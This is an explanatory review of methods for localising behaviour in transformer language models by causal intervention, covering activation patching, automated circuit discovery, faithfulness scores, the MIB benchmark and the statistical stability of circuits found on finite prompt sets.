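# Evaluating localisation of neural network behaviour under multiple or shifting objectives

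## How behaviour is located by intervention, and what makes up the objective

Localisation means finding which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour. It is one of the main tasks of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside a network. Researchers usually localise behaviour by intervention. They alter one internal part while the network runs, let everything after it recompute, and check whether the output changes. Observation alone isn't enough, because a part may carry information that the output doesn't depend on. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) date the wide uptake of such work to 2020, when Jesse Vig and colleagues published a way to score the causal importance of neurons and attention heads.

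To measure whether an intervention changed a model's output, researchers must first choose what to measure and on which inputs. They usually average one metric over one finite set of prompts. But people rarely want only one thing from a language model, and what they want changes. It is not yet known whether a localisation result obtained with one metric and one prompt set holds under multiple or shifting objectives, and the answer depends largely on the details of the procedure.

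### The parts of a transformer

Most of this research concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream. Two kinds of component read from the stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, while MLP blocks (multi-layer perceptrons, or feed-forward blocks) process each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. The usual test model is GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each.

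Researchers can intervene on a whole layer, one head, one MLP block, one neuron (a single entry in a vector), or a direction (a weighted combination of neurons). Directions often match human-recognisable concepts better than single neurons do, but Mueller and colleagues point out in their survey that finding them requires machinery outside the network.

Researchers can also intervene on the connections between components. Each component's input is the sum of earlier components' outputs, so it has a connection, or edge, from each of them. A researcher can change what one component passes to another without altering the first component's other connections. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting attention heads and MLP blocks as the components.

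### One prompt, three runs

The standard worked example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied in GPT-2 small. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. The average across 100,000 such sentences was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

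Activation patching replaces an internal activation with its value from another run and measures the change in the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For one attention head and the prompt above, they go like this:

1. The clean run. Give the model the prompt and save the head's output.
2. The counterfactual run. Give the model a changed prompt, with the second "John" replaced by "Mary". Now "John" is the right answer, so the logit difference, still taken as Mary minus John, comes out negative.
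3. The patched run. Give the model the changed prompt again, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Everything downstream recomputes. Take the logit difference once more.

As an invented example, suppose the three runs give 3.5, −3.5 and −1.4. The patch moved the output by 2.1 out of a possible 7.0, so the head's normalised effect is 0.3. A value of 0 would mean the patch did nothing, and 1 would mean this head alone restored the clean behaviour. Zhang and Nanda repeated the procedure for every head, averaged over 500 prompts, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the mean.

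This kind of measurement has a name from causal statistics, the indirect effect, because it concerns the influence that the input has on the output by way of some part in between. Write m for the metric, x for the prompt and z for the component's activation. In the survey by Mueller and colleagues the definition is

IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value the component takes by itself on this prompt and z₂ is the replacement. The "do" marks a value that the experimenter forces. Papers differ on which term they subtract from which, so the sign of a reported effect means little until one has checked the convention.

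### Restoring is not the reverse of removing

The three runs above put a clean activation into a counterfactual run, but one can also put a counterfactual activation into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the first direction denoising and the second noising. They warn that the two are not symmetric, since denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary.

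In their logic-gate example, component C produces the answer only if A and B both carry the right signal. Restoring A alone doesn't restore the behaviour, since B is still wrong, so a sweep that restores one component at a time finds only C. Removing either A or B breaks the behaviour, so a sweep that removes one component at a time finds all three. If C needs only one of A and B, the results reverse. Restoring either one restores the behaviour, but removing either one changes nothing, because the other still carries the right signal.

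Wang and colleagues observed this kind of covering when they removed, all at once, three "name mover" heads they had identified as copying the answer into the output. The logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally do this job took it over. A researcher who judged the name movers by removal alone would have concluded that they hardly mattered.

Restoring a late component's clean activation can bring back the whole behaviour, because that activation already reflects the clean output of everything before it. The earlier components can then appear to contribute nothing, even though the restored activation depends on them.

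Removal, or ablation, also needs a replacement value. Zero ablation uses zeros, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones. Mean ablation uses an average over some dataset, which deletes whatever varies across that dataset and keeps whatever is constant. Resample ablation uses the value from another input, usually the counterfactual one. Kevin Meng and colleagues' work on factual recall made another method well known, which corrupts the prompt by adding random noise to its token embeddings. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which keep the grammar but remove the information that a name repeats. An average over the IOI sentences themselves would have kept that information too, since a name repeats in every one of them.

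### From single effects to a circuit

A sweep gives one score per component, while a circuit is a claim that a set of components and connections together carry out the behaviour. Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand, working backwards from the output, and ended with 26 heads. Some detect that "John" has occurred before, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", the name movers copy the name that remains, and two heads make the right answer less likely.

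Adding up the scores of single components is not a reliable way to find such a set of components, because their effects can interact. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) patched pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on a gender-bias dataset, then subtracted the sum of the two separate effects from the joint effect. For some pairs, the difference was far from zero. Automated methods account for these interactions to different degrees.

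*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) presents Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which starts from the whole graph and tests edges one at a time, working back from the output towards the input. At each edge, it substitutes the counterfactual activation and measures how much further the output distribution drifts from the full model's. If the extra drift is below a threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge before testing the next one. On the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm must run the model again for every edge, and in one experiment the order in which it visited the edges changed the result.

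Edge attribution patching estimates all those effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, score each edge as

(counterfactual activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

The gradient measures how fast the metric changes with the activation. Multiplying it by the actual change in the activation gives a linear estimate of patching's effect. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every edge, and the researcher keeps the top k. The estimate is rough, and on a task about Python docstrings it agreed poorly with the exact effects (R² = 0.27). Even so, the resulting circuits matched those found by hand better than ACDC's did on two of three tasks.

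The guess fails completely where the gradient is zero. This is always the case for KL divergence, a measure of how far one output distribution lies from another, because it is at its minimum when the model is unaltered. Hanna and colleagues addressed this with EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), which averages the gradient over several points, five in their experiments, on the straight line between the counterfactual input and the clean one. Averaging helps because the gradient is usually nonzero somewhere along the line, even if it is zero at one end. On subject–verb agreement, the original method produced completely unfaithful circuits at every size below 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG avoided the problem.

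Mask learning selects a subset of edges through training. Each edge gets a trainable weight between 0 and 1, while the model's own weights stay frozen, as in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024). Training adjusts the edge weights to keep the output close to the full model's with as few edges as possible, and rounding them at the end determines which edges are kept. Because the edge weights are trained together, the method can pick up joint effects that scoring each edge separately would miss.

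### Scoring a circuit and comparing two

Faithfulness is the usual score for a finished circuit. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and checks how much of the metric is left. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for localisation methods, use the form

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m(G) is the metric for the full model, m(C) the metric with only the circuit intact, and m(∅) the metric with every component ablated. Say the full model has a logit difference of 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5, and the circuit 2.9. Then f = 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.8.

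The score f can exceed 1 or fall below 0, so it is not a percentage. If the same circuit leaves out the heads that push against the right answer, the logit difference might rise to 4.1, giving f = 1.2. If it keeps those heads but leaves out the name movers, the logit difference might fall to −0.1, giving f = −0.2. The score also depends on the baseline and the type of ablation. Wang and colleagues reported that their IOI circuit reached 87% of the model's performance, but they compared m(C) with m(G) directly, without subtracting m(∅), so their figure is not necessarily equivalent to an f of 0.87. In a LessWrong post about these scores, Niels and Iván describe a constant sub-circuit that would look essential under zero ablation but dispensable under resampling.

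Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had been using faithfulness for two purposes: to find the parts that help with a task, for which higher is better, and to find every part that affects it, helpful or harmful, for which 1 is best. Their benchmark scores the two separately. Both scores cover a range of circuit sizes, so the ranking doesn't depend on a single cut-off. EAP-IG did best on average. Exact patching of every edge did not always win, although it computes the effects that the gradient methods approximate. On IOI, exact patching was nearly perfect in GPT-2 small but poor in Qwen-2.5, a more recent small model. Mueller and colleagues suspect that they ran it on too few examples, and that testing edges one at a time is a poor guide to the effect of removing them together. The second explanation can't be complete, since the mask-learning method in the comparison considers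 many edges at once and did not come top either. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers the competition that followed, reports that combining several methods worked particularly well, as did filtering out components with unstable contributions.

A faithful circuit can still be incomplete. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and needs only one, a circuit containing just one of them is fully faithful. Wang and colleagues therefore added a completeness test, which checks whether the circuit and the full model still perform alike after the same heads are removed from both. Their circuit passed when they removed random heads, but when they searched for the worst case, they found removals that produced a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

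Researchers mostly compare two circuits by their overlap, measured with the Jaccard index. This is the number of edges (or components) in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. If a circuit of 40 edges and one of 60 share 20 edges, their overlap is 20 / 80 = 0.25. The result depends on whether one counts edges or components. Hanna and colleagues found component overlaps of at least 0.25 between all the tasks they compared, while edge overlap was often 0.05 to 0.15.

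They also ran transfer tests, in which a circuit found on one task has to perform another. Overlap and transfer were correlated across all pairs of tasks (0.86 for components), but in the middle of the range overlap predicted transfer poorly. The circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other" should give "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country shared 58% of their components. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, while the capital circuit reached 0.2 on the category task. Overlap is symmetrical, so it can't measure this difference, which probably arises here because the category circuit is much larger.

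### The choices inside an objective

Yan and colleagues write the search down as a single problem: among all sets of at most S components, find the one that maximises

(1/M) · Σ ℓ(prompt i, with the set patched)

where ℓ is the metric and the sum runs over the M prompts of the dataset. The counterfactual inputs and the replacement values are in there too, inside the word "patched". So an objective consists of five choices, and the IOI study shows what each looks like in practice.

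| Choice | In the study by Wang and colleagues | Effect of choosing otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Logit of the unrepeated name minus logit of the repeated one | The probability of "Mary" alone also credits components that favour names in general |
| Dataset | Sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects | Sentences with other patterns of repetition may involve other components |
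| Counterfactual input | The same sentence with three unrelated names | Swapping which name repeats hides components that only register that some name does |
| Replacement value | Average over the counterfactual sentences, template by template | Zeros also delete constant signals that later components rely on |
| Size limit | None in advance, but every head kept had to make a measurable difference | A fixed budget of edges cuts off the weakest contributors |

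The counterfactual input is the easiest of these to overlook. Patching finds only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with Merkel and Biden, but misses any that handle political leaders in general or the fact that the answer must be a country, because those behave the same way on both prompts. Mueller and colleagues note that in IOI, replacing a name with a random one changes the task to choosing the right name over a random name. They conclude that the counterfactual and the metric each help to define the task.

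Even for a fixed objective, the circuit found depends on the search method, its settings and the scale of the components. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) therefore describes a circuit as a product of the whole estimation procedure and not of the model alone. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit by its measured performance, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the target task.

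### Ways the target can move

The formula of Yan and colleagues includes one metric, one dataset and one set of model weights, but not the intended use of the result, and any of these can vary.

An objective may include several metrics. For example, a developer might want to find the components that contribute to gender bias but do not also hold factual knowledge. Yan and colleagues study both behaviours, using a separate metric and counterfactual for each. For bias, they swap "she" for "he" and compare the odds of a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation. For knowledge, they add noise to the prompt "Steve Jobs was the founder of" and measure how much the probability of "Apple" falls. A search that serves both aims has to weigh one metric against the other or return a range of trade-offs instead of a single set of components.

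The data can change while the metric and the model stay the same. Wang and colleagues wrote prompts that repeat both names, for instance by inserting the sentence "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the usual prompt. The average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23% of the time. They used their knowledge of the circuit to design these prompts but could not fully explain what the heads were doing on them, because the data used to find the circuit did not contain this pattern.

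Further training changes the weights, so different components may satisfy exactly the same objective. The data often changes too, because people usually retrain a model to use it on something new. A comparison of circuits before and after retraining therefore has to separate the effects of the new weights from those of the new data.

The faithfulness measurement stays the same whatever the components will be used for. Yan and colleagues mention later knowledge editing and fine-tuning as reasons to want a small set of components, but faithfulness measures only the effect of ablating everything outside that set, not the effect of rewriting the weights inside it.

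Finally, researchers may not have fully described the behaviour they want to locate. In their survey, Mueller and colleagues describe a model that refuses a request. It may have done so because of an internal concept of toxicity, or because the request mentioned a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. If toxicity and mentions of the group always occur together in the dataset, a metric that records refusals fits both explanations equally well, and so does any circuit that scores well on it. The objective doesn't specify which explanation the researcher meant.

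## The case for fixing one metric and one dataset in advance

A causal question about which parts of a network matter must specify what they matter for. An indirect effect is the difference between two values of a metric, so it is undefined without one. One response to multiple or shifting objectives is therefore to choose one metric and one dataset, find the components that matter for that metric on that dataset, and run a new search for each new objective.

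Fixing the metric and dataset also makes methods comparable, since two searches that try to raise the same number on the same prompts can be ranked by their scores. It makes the search feasible, because a computer can use the gradient of a single number to search far more sets of components than anyone could test one by one. Committing to the metric beforehand also stops researchers from trying several and reporting the most flattering, which is why medical trials register a primary outcome before they recruit patients.

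Someone with two aims can still run two searches, or express the trade-off in a single formula, but this means repeating work. According to *MechRL* (2026), which presents a reinforcement-learning approach to circuit discovery, earlier methods fit each mask from scratch for one behaviour and cannot reuse it for another.

### The problem and its metric

Yan and colleagues use one metric and one dataset, fixed in advance, throughout their search for the set of at most S components with the highest average ℓ. Each component has an entry mᵢ, which is 1 if the researcher patches it and 0 if not.

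Their metric for gender bias is a ratio of ratios. Take the prompt "The technician told the customer that she". The stereotypical continuation is "could pay with cash", which makes the customer the woman, and the anti-stereotypical one is "had completed the repair". Let r be the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation divided by that of the stereotypical one, with each probability averaged over the tokens of the continuation. Then

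ℓ = (r after patching / r before patching) − 1

Suppose r is 0.2 in the unaltered model. The researcher runs the same prompt with "he" instead of "she" and copies some heads' attention weights from that run into the original run. This patch raises r to 0.3, so ℓ = 0.3/0.2 − 1 = 0.5. A score of 0 means the patch did not change the bias, and a negative score means the patched components had been counteracting the stereotype.

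An unbiased model has r = 1, but ℓ can be higher when r overshoots that value. Moving r from 0.2 to 1 scores 4, while moving it to 5, an equal bias in the opposite direction, scores 24. The search therefore looks for the components that shift the bias most, which may not be the ones to patch if the goal is a fair model.

### Turning a choice into a weight

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 10¹⁹ ways to choose 14 of them, too many to test. The simplest shortcut, top-k selection, patches each head alone and keeps the S heads that score best. Greedy selection adds one head at a time and retests all the remaining heads at every step. To select 40% of the 384 heads in GPT-2 medium, greedy selection needs about 47,000 interventions on the dataset, while top-k needs 384.

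Yan and colleagues' algorithm, PGB-CT (penalised gradient-based causal tracing), is a form of mask learning. It lets each mᵢ take any value between 0 and 1 and blends the two activations accordingly:

patched activation = (1 − mᵢ) · own activation + mᵢ · counterfactual activation

At mᵢ = 0.3, the component passes on 70% of its own activation and 30% of the counterfactual one. Partial patches have no meaning as an answer, but they make ℓ a smooth function of the weights, so one backward pass shows how to adjust all of them. The algorithm then minimises

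1/(1 + ℓ) + λ₁ Σ mᵢ + λ₂ Σ mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)

The first term uses 1/(1 + ℓ) instead of ℓ because ℓ is a ratio with no upper limit, and a huge ℓ can produce huge gradients. An ℓ of 0.5 becomes 0.67, and an ℓ of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. On the full dataset, this doesn't change which set is best, since a higher ℓ always gives a lower 1/(1 + ℓ).

The λ₁ term penalises every weight, which keeps the set small. The λ₂ term is largest at 0.5 and disappears at 0 and 1, so it discourages half-patched components. Together they push a weight towards 1 if it is above (1 + λ₁/λ₂)/2 and towards 0 if it is below. With λ₁ = 0.0001 and λ₂ = 0.001, which Yan and colleagues used in one comparison, this threshold is 0.55. Every weight starts at 0.5, so it falls towards 0 unless the metric raises it. Both penalties start small and grow during training, so the metric can raise weights before the penalties reach full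 strength. In a test on GPT-2 small, the algorithm could not reach a sparse solution without the λ₁ term, and removing the λ₂ term lowered the scores.

After each pass through the data, the algorithm rounds the weights at 0.5 and counts the components that remain. It stops once there are S or fewer. The formula above does not include S, so the user has to tune the penalties until the count falls to S or below.

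Rounding can spoil a solution if many weights are still near 0.5, because the rounded patch then differs a lot from the one the algorithm optimised. Yan and colleagues say this is why an earlier mask-learning method by Xander Davies and colleagues (2023), designed to combine several requirements, did poorly in their tests. *IBCircuit* (2026) also learns weights for all components together and needs the task in advance, but it balances how informative the circuit is about the task against how much of the model it keeps.

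### What the search found

The scores below come from patching 10% of the attention heads, on two datasets of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The single-head column gives the best score for any one head.

| Model and dataset | Best single head | Top-k | Greedy | PGB-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, WinoBias | 0.105 | 0.108 | 0.111 | 0.109 |
| GPT-2 medium, WinoGender | 0.189 | 0.191 | 0.208 | 0.203 |
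| GPT-2 medium, WinoBias | 0.377 | 0.374 | 0.391 | 0.381 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoGender | not given | 0.450 | not run | 0.366 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WinoBias | not given | 0.279 | not run | 0.752 |

On the GPT-2 models, PGB-CT's results come close to those of greedy selection, and it takes far less time. For GPT-2 medium on WinoGender, it took 1.56 minutes, compared with 2.76 for top-k and 357 for a greedy search that ran until it had selected 40% of the heads. Yan and colleagues report these as speedups of 1.76 and 229 times. Top-k was faster on GPT-2 small, but its running time grows with the number of components, and on GPT-2 XL it took 29 minutes, compared with 3.5 for PGB-CT.

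The gains look more modest when compared with the single-head column. In GPT-2 medium on WinoBias, one head out of 384 scores 0.377, and the best set of about 38 heads scores only 0.391. The top-k set scores lower than its best head alone, so the lower-ranked heads must have cancelled part of that head's effect. Searching for sets matters more in other cases, such as GPT-2 small on WinoGender, where the score rises from 0.019 with one head to 0.040 with 10% of the heads.

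Llama-3.2-1B complicates the comparison. On WinoGender, top-k beats PGB-CT at 10%, but its score then falls as it adds more heads, to 0.366 at 40%. Since the problem asks for *at most* S components, the 10% top-k set also qualifies at 20%, where its 0.450 still beats PGB-CT's 0.444. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee the best possible set, as Yan and colleagues acknowledge, and at 20% it missed a better one. On WinoBias, the same top-k method does worse than the best of 1,000 random sets, which scored 0.322.

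### When effects don't add up

Top-k selection would be enough if the effect of patching a set of components were the sum of their individual effects. But Yan and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 36 heads in three layers of GPT-2 small and from its 12 MLP layers, and found that some pairs had a larger effect than that sum and others had a smaller one.

Part of this is arithmetic. If two patches each double r and don't interact, each scores ℓ = 1, but together they quadruple r and score 3, one more than the sum. This extra is the product of the two scores, so it is tiny for heads in GPT-2 small, which score about 0.1 or lower. For MLP neurons it is very large. On Professions, a dataset of sentences such as "The nurse said that", patching up to 15% of the neurons in DistilGPT2 scored 2,308. That is at most 691 neurons, and 691 neurons that each independently raised r by about 1.1% would produce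 the same score. So the near-exponential growth that Yan and colleagues describe as a surprising non-linearity doesn't by itself show that neurons interact.

The comparison with top-k is better evidence. Top-k, which ranks neurons one at a time, reached only 149. If the neurons simply multiplied r by fixed amounts, top-k should have done nearly as well as any other method.

The search also depends on what counts as one component. When Yan and colleagues pooled heads with single neurons, the algorithm selected neurons almost exclusively. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons and 384 heads, and the neurons' combined effect is much stronger. When they instead treated all the neurons in a layer as one component, the search returned a mixture, such as eight heads and two MLP blocks in LLaMA-13B.

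A fixed objective also doesn't pick out a unique set of heads. On GPT-2 small with WinoBias, the heads that PGB-CT chose had an overlap of 0.64 with the greedy set and 0.44 with the top-k set. For two sets of equal size, an overlap of 0.44 means that nearly 40% of the heads in each are missing from the other. Yet the three methods had similar scores with 20% of the heads (0.115 for PGB-CT, 0.116 for greedy and 0.111 for top-k).

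### Search data and test data

These scores seem to come from the same prompts that guided the search. PGB-CT draws its batches from the dataset over which it averages the metric. Yan and colleagues describe no held-out prompts for WinoGender (44 examples), Professions (2,873 examples) or the 200 factual statements they sampled from CounterFact. WinoBias has a development split of 160 examples and a test split of 130, but they used only the development split, citing its stability in earlier work.

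Scoring circuits on the same 44 sentences used to find them is fair for comparing optimisers, because every method had the same prompts. It is weak evidence about the model, since a flexible search over hundreds of heads can exploit chance features of those sentences. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) is more careful, extracting circuits from a training set and measuring all accuracies on separate prompts.

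It is also unclear which metric produced the factual scores. Yan and colleagues define the factual metric as the drop in the probability of the right answer, which can't exceed 1, but they report CounterFact scores as high as 21,156. They must have used a different metric, perhaps a ratio like the one for bias.

### What an average hides

Suppose one patch gives ℓ = 0.5 on each of ten prompts, and another gives ℓ = 5 on one prompt and 0 on the other nine. Both average 0.5, so the objective ranks them equally. But the second patch affects the behaviour on only one prompt, so it would not be useful to someone who wanted to reduce bias in general.

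A ratio makes this worse because it can rise without limit but can't take ℓ below −1. If a patch doubles r on one prompt and halves it on another, the scores are 1 and −0.5, which average to 0.25 even though doubling and halving cancel out.

In GPT-2 medium, patching at most 5% of the neurons gave an average ℓ of 68 million on Professions. A single prompt with a score of about 200 billion could produce that average, even if the other 2,872 prompts scored zero. However the scores were distributed, the patched model must have given the stereotypical pronoun almost no probability on at least one prompt, which looks more like damage to the model than reduced bias.

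I think the problem here is the metric, not the policy. Averaging the logarithm of the ratio would treat doubling and halving alike, and reporting the spread across prompts would expose the one-sentence case. But researchers often discover such defects only after a search has exploited them. They then have to choose a new metric with the results in view, which fixing it in advance was meant to prevent.

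Yan and colleagues list as a limitation that "a single fixed target metric or objective is specified in advance" for a finite dataset. Their framework accepts many metrics, but each search uses only one.

### From one objective to a public ranking

The MIB benchmark applies the same policy to a whole field. It fixes the models, the tasks and the counterfactual for each prompt. The circuit tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours stated in the prompt, and grade-school science questions. It includes a model on a task only if the model gets at least 75% right.

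MIB also uses held-out data. Entrants find circuits on a training set, tune their methods on a validation set, and upload the result for scoring on a private test set. For IOI, the private set has names and objects that don't occur in the public data. Some of the sets are small, though, with only 110 training prompts and 50 private test prompts for the colour questions.

A shared metric and dataset make new work easy to compare with earlier work. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient calculation in two of MIB's best methods with a different rule, then compares the results with the scores already published for the originals.

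Fixing the metric and dataset can also show where a method fails. In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, written for a competition built on MIB, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the usual edge scores but replaced the greedy step that assembles a circuit from them with integer linear programming, which finds the set of connected edges with the highest total score. This easily beat the greedy step on total score but barely improved faithfulness, which suggests that the weakness lay in the edge scores rather than the assembly step.

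Their results also show why the held-out sets matter. For IOI in GPT-2 small, their chosen combination of methods raised one of the two MIB scores from 2.93 to 3.18 on the validation set, but only from 2.49 to 2.51 on the public test set.

A second track of the competition asked entrants to locate a named variable, such as the country a city is in, inside the model's activations. The baseline was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns which directions of an internal state to patch to change the output as desired. One team added non-linear functions to it and raised the average score for the country variable in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. But *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* warns that a flexible enough function may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. The score is the share of prompts on which the patch has the expected effect, so it can't distinguish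 the two cases.

### Two scores, two rankings

MIB's two circuit scores summarise a curve of faithfulness measured at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and lower is better.

CPR and CMD rank methods differently. Nikankin and colleagues tried a filter that recomputes the edge scores on resampled training data and keeps only edges whose effect is consistently positive or consistently negative. On the validation sets, adding it to the greedy method improved CPR in all six combinations of model and task but worsened CMD in four. For IOI in Qwen-2.5, CPR rose by 16% while CMD worsened from 0.025 to 0.285.

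The private test results were similarly split between metrics. The entry by Nikankin and colleagues was especially strong on CMD, while the entry by Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the best CPR scores. The latter averaged the edge scores of several methods, including a learned mask that started from gradient estimates. On the colour questions in Llama-3.1, the Nikankin entry had a far worse CMD than plain edge attribution patching (0.45 against 0.09) but a better CPR (1.22 against 1.00). *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* concludes that there is no clear winner and the best method seems to depend on the metric.

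The disagreement affects the circuits as well as the rankings. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the hybrid method by Mondorf and colleagues scored a CPR of 2.43 and a CMD of 0.03. These scores must come from different series of circuits, because circuits whose faithfulness is on average within 0.03 of the full model's can't have an average faithfulness of 2.43. As Nikankin and colleagues explain, MIB's code ranks edges by their signed scores for CPR, which leaves harmful edges until last, and by absolute size for CMD, which adds strongly harmful edges early. The same edge scores therefore produce one circuit for performing the task and another for imitating the model, even when the model, the prompts and the logit difference are fixed.

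## The case for treating a circuit as an estimate from a sample

The prompts used to find a circuit are usually a sample. If Wang and colleagues had filled in their IOI templates a second time, they would have got different sentences and slightly different scores. Held-out prompts like those in MIB test whether a finished circuit still performs on new sentences, but not whether a researcher starting from those sentences would have found the same circuit.

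Méloux and colleagues treat a component's importance as its average effect over all the prompts a researcher might have drawn, and a published circuit as one estimate of which components are important. They think that a circuit, like any estimate, should come with a measure of how much it would change on another sample of prompts.

Shortly before this proposal, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) applied statistical tests to six published circuits. The tests checked whether each circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it and whether it contains unnecessary parts. Circuits hard-coded into a model met these criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. But the tests evaluate a circuit that has already been found, so it could pass even if another sample of prompts would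 have led to a different circuit.

### From an average effect to a circuit

Take an edge e, a prompt x and a counterfactual prompt x′, and let S(e, x, x′) be the indirect effect of patching e with its activation from x′. Méloux and colleagues define the edge's importance as

μ(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)]

where the expectation runs over the joint distribution of prompts and counterfactuals. Nobody can run the model on the whole distribution, so researchers average S over a finite dataset. They then apply a selection rule, such as keeping the k edges with the highest averages.

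A small error in an average can change which edges the selection rule includes in the circuit. Suppose two edges have true importances of 0.10 and 0.08, their effects vary independently of each other across prompts, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the circuit has room for only one of them. The difference between their averages over n prompts has a standard error of 0.5 · √(2/n). With 100 independent prompts, the standard error is 0.071, more than three times the true difference, and the rule selects the weaker edge in about 39% of samples. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0071 and the rule selects the weaker edge in about 0.2% of samples.

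More data reduces only sampling error. Suppose the true importances are 0.07 and 0.09 on prompts with a different sentence structure. Averaging over a million prompts with the original structure would only make the researcher more certain of an order that is wrong for the new prompts.

### How much scores and circuits vary

Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual IOI and Greater-Than prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects from gradients, using edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. So an edge matters more on some prompts than on others, and the gradient estimate adds further noise.

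The two edges would swap places less often if their scores varied less across prompts than in the example above. With a standard deviation half of each edge's mean, they would swap in about 0.1% of samples of 100 prompts, rising to about 6% if the standard deviation equalled the mean. But GPT-2 small has so many edges that a cut-off is likely to fall among scores much closer together than 0.10 and 0.08.

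Méloux and colleagues then tested whole circuits, which they found with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. In the bootstrap test, they made 100 datasets by resampling the original prompts with replacement, repeated the search on each dataset and measured the overlap between every pair of circuits. They also ran the search on newly generated datasets and on paraphrased prompts, but did not paraphrase the agreement task because its prompts are too simple. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

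| Task and model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, new data | Overlap, paraphrases | Error, bootstrap | Error, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than, Llama-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI, Llama-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
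| Agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement, Llama-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The average overlap was 0.56 for bootstrap samples, 0.79 for new data and 0.80 for paraphrases. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.56 share about 72% of their edges. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest that a circuit should have an average overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples to be called stable. The only circuit in the table that meets this minimum is the one for agreement in GPT-2 small, which has a single edge.

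The Llama results are weaker evidence than they look. On IOI, the circuits in Llama-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, depending on the settings. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 6/8 = 0.75, which is below the minimum. These circuits also disagreed with the model on 69% of prompts, so they explain little of its behaviour. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small is a fairer test because it had about 20 edges and an error of 0.11, but its overlap was still only 0.67.

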